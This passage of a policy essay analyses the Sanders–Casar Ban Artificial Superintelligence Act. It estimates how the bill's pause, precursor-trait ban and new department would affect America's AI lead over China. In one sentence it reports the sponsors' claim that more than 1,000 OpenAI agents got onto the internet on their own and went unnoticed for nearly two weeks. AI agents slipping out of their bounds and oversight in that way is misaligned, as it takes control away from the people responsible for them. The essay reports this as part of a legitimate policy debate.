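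Alexander has sharper answers to two other defences of chip sales. Some people say scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. He asks them whether America should then pass safety rules a hundred times stricter, since these would leave its own companies with fewer chips and, by the same logic, make them more efficient too. Others say a modest American lead would keep Beijing from panicking and working harder to catch up. He replies that they then can't object to a safety law on the grounds that it might shrink the lead.

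### The Sanders–Casar bill

Lawmakers often put several kinds of restraint in one bill. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports for the Associated Press that it has little chance in a Republican Congress. It is still a useful test because a single verdict on the whole bill would be wrong about some of its parts.

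| Part of the bill | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| Federal approval before a company deploys an advanced model to the public | Mostly delays products |
| Immediate pause on advanced AI until a new department has rules | Ends a seven-month lead after seven months, or after 14 if half the delay passes through |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence and on systems with "precursor" traits | China eventually passes the United States unless it joins or can't make progress alone |
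| Duty to seek international agreements | Preserves the lead if China agrees and complies |
| Export controls | Lengthen the lead or protect it |

The pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). That is a tenth of SB 53's threshold and about three times what DeepSeek used to train V3. The pause has no fixed length and ends when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), so slow reviews could delay research as well as sales.

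A slow start at the department could therefore affect competition with China more than anything in its eventual rules. If Congress set up the department within four months, even the shortest lead in the range would roughly survive. If setting it up took two years, the pass-through would have to exceed 70 percent to preserve a seven-month lead.

The permanent ban is broader than its name suggests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's text, which bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six precursor traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The libertarian magazine is hostile to the bill, but its point is strong because it quotes the sponsors themselves saying that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that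 reading, the ban would cover current frontier models, and it wouldn't end when the department finished its rules.

Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might win some Republican votes. How much it would slow American companies depends on what it forbids. Amodei says self-improvement ranges from everyday uses, such as having a model write code for filtering data, to models that build their successors without human intervention. He says AI can't do the latter yet, so banning only that would slow companies little now.

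Forbidding all use of AI in AI research for a year would set Anthropic back roughly five months if AI accounts for 80 percent of the company's acceleration, as METR guessed. Without AI, the company would fall from twice its historical rate to 1.2 times, a delay of 12 × (1 − 1.2/2) months. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, the delay would be under three months. With a seven-month lead, the United States would stay ahead for that first year, but the yearly delay would grow as AI did more of the research.

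The sponsors' case rests mainly on the danger of continuing AI development. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they point out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had got onto the internet on their own. If they are right about how likely a catastrophe is, losing the lead could be the lesser harm. But this defence works only while the American pause prevents anyone from building the dangerous system, which is seven months if the US starts with a seven-month lead and there is no pass-through.

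Gary Marcus, the psychologist who testified beside Altman in 2023, accepts only parts of the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says the country certainly needs an AI agency and may need a temporary pause, perhaps for a number of years, but he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. For competition with China, though, whether a pause is unilateral matters more than whether it is permanent. If the United States paused alone for three years, it would lose an eight-month lead unless more than three quarters of the delay passed through to China.

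Sanders called for an "immediate global PAUSE" in a post that Marcus quotes, but the bill's pause is domestic and would start whether or not other countries agreed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, makes international agreements a goal of American policy rather than a condition of the pause. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Congress could meet much of that objection by setting the domestic pause to end before America's lead ran out, and renewing it only if China had adopted a pause that inspectors could check.
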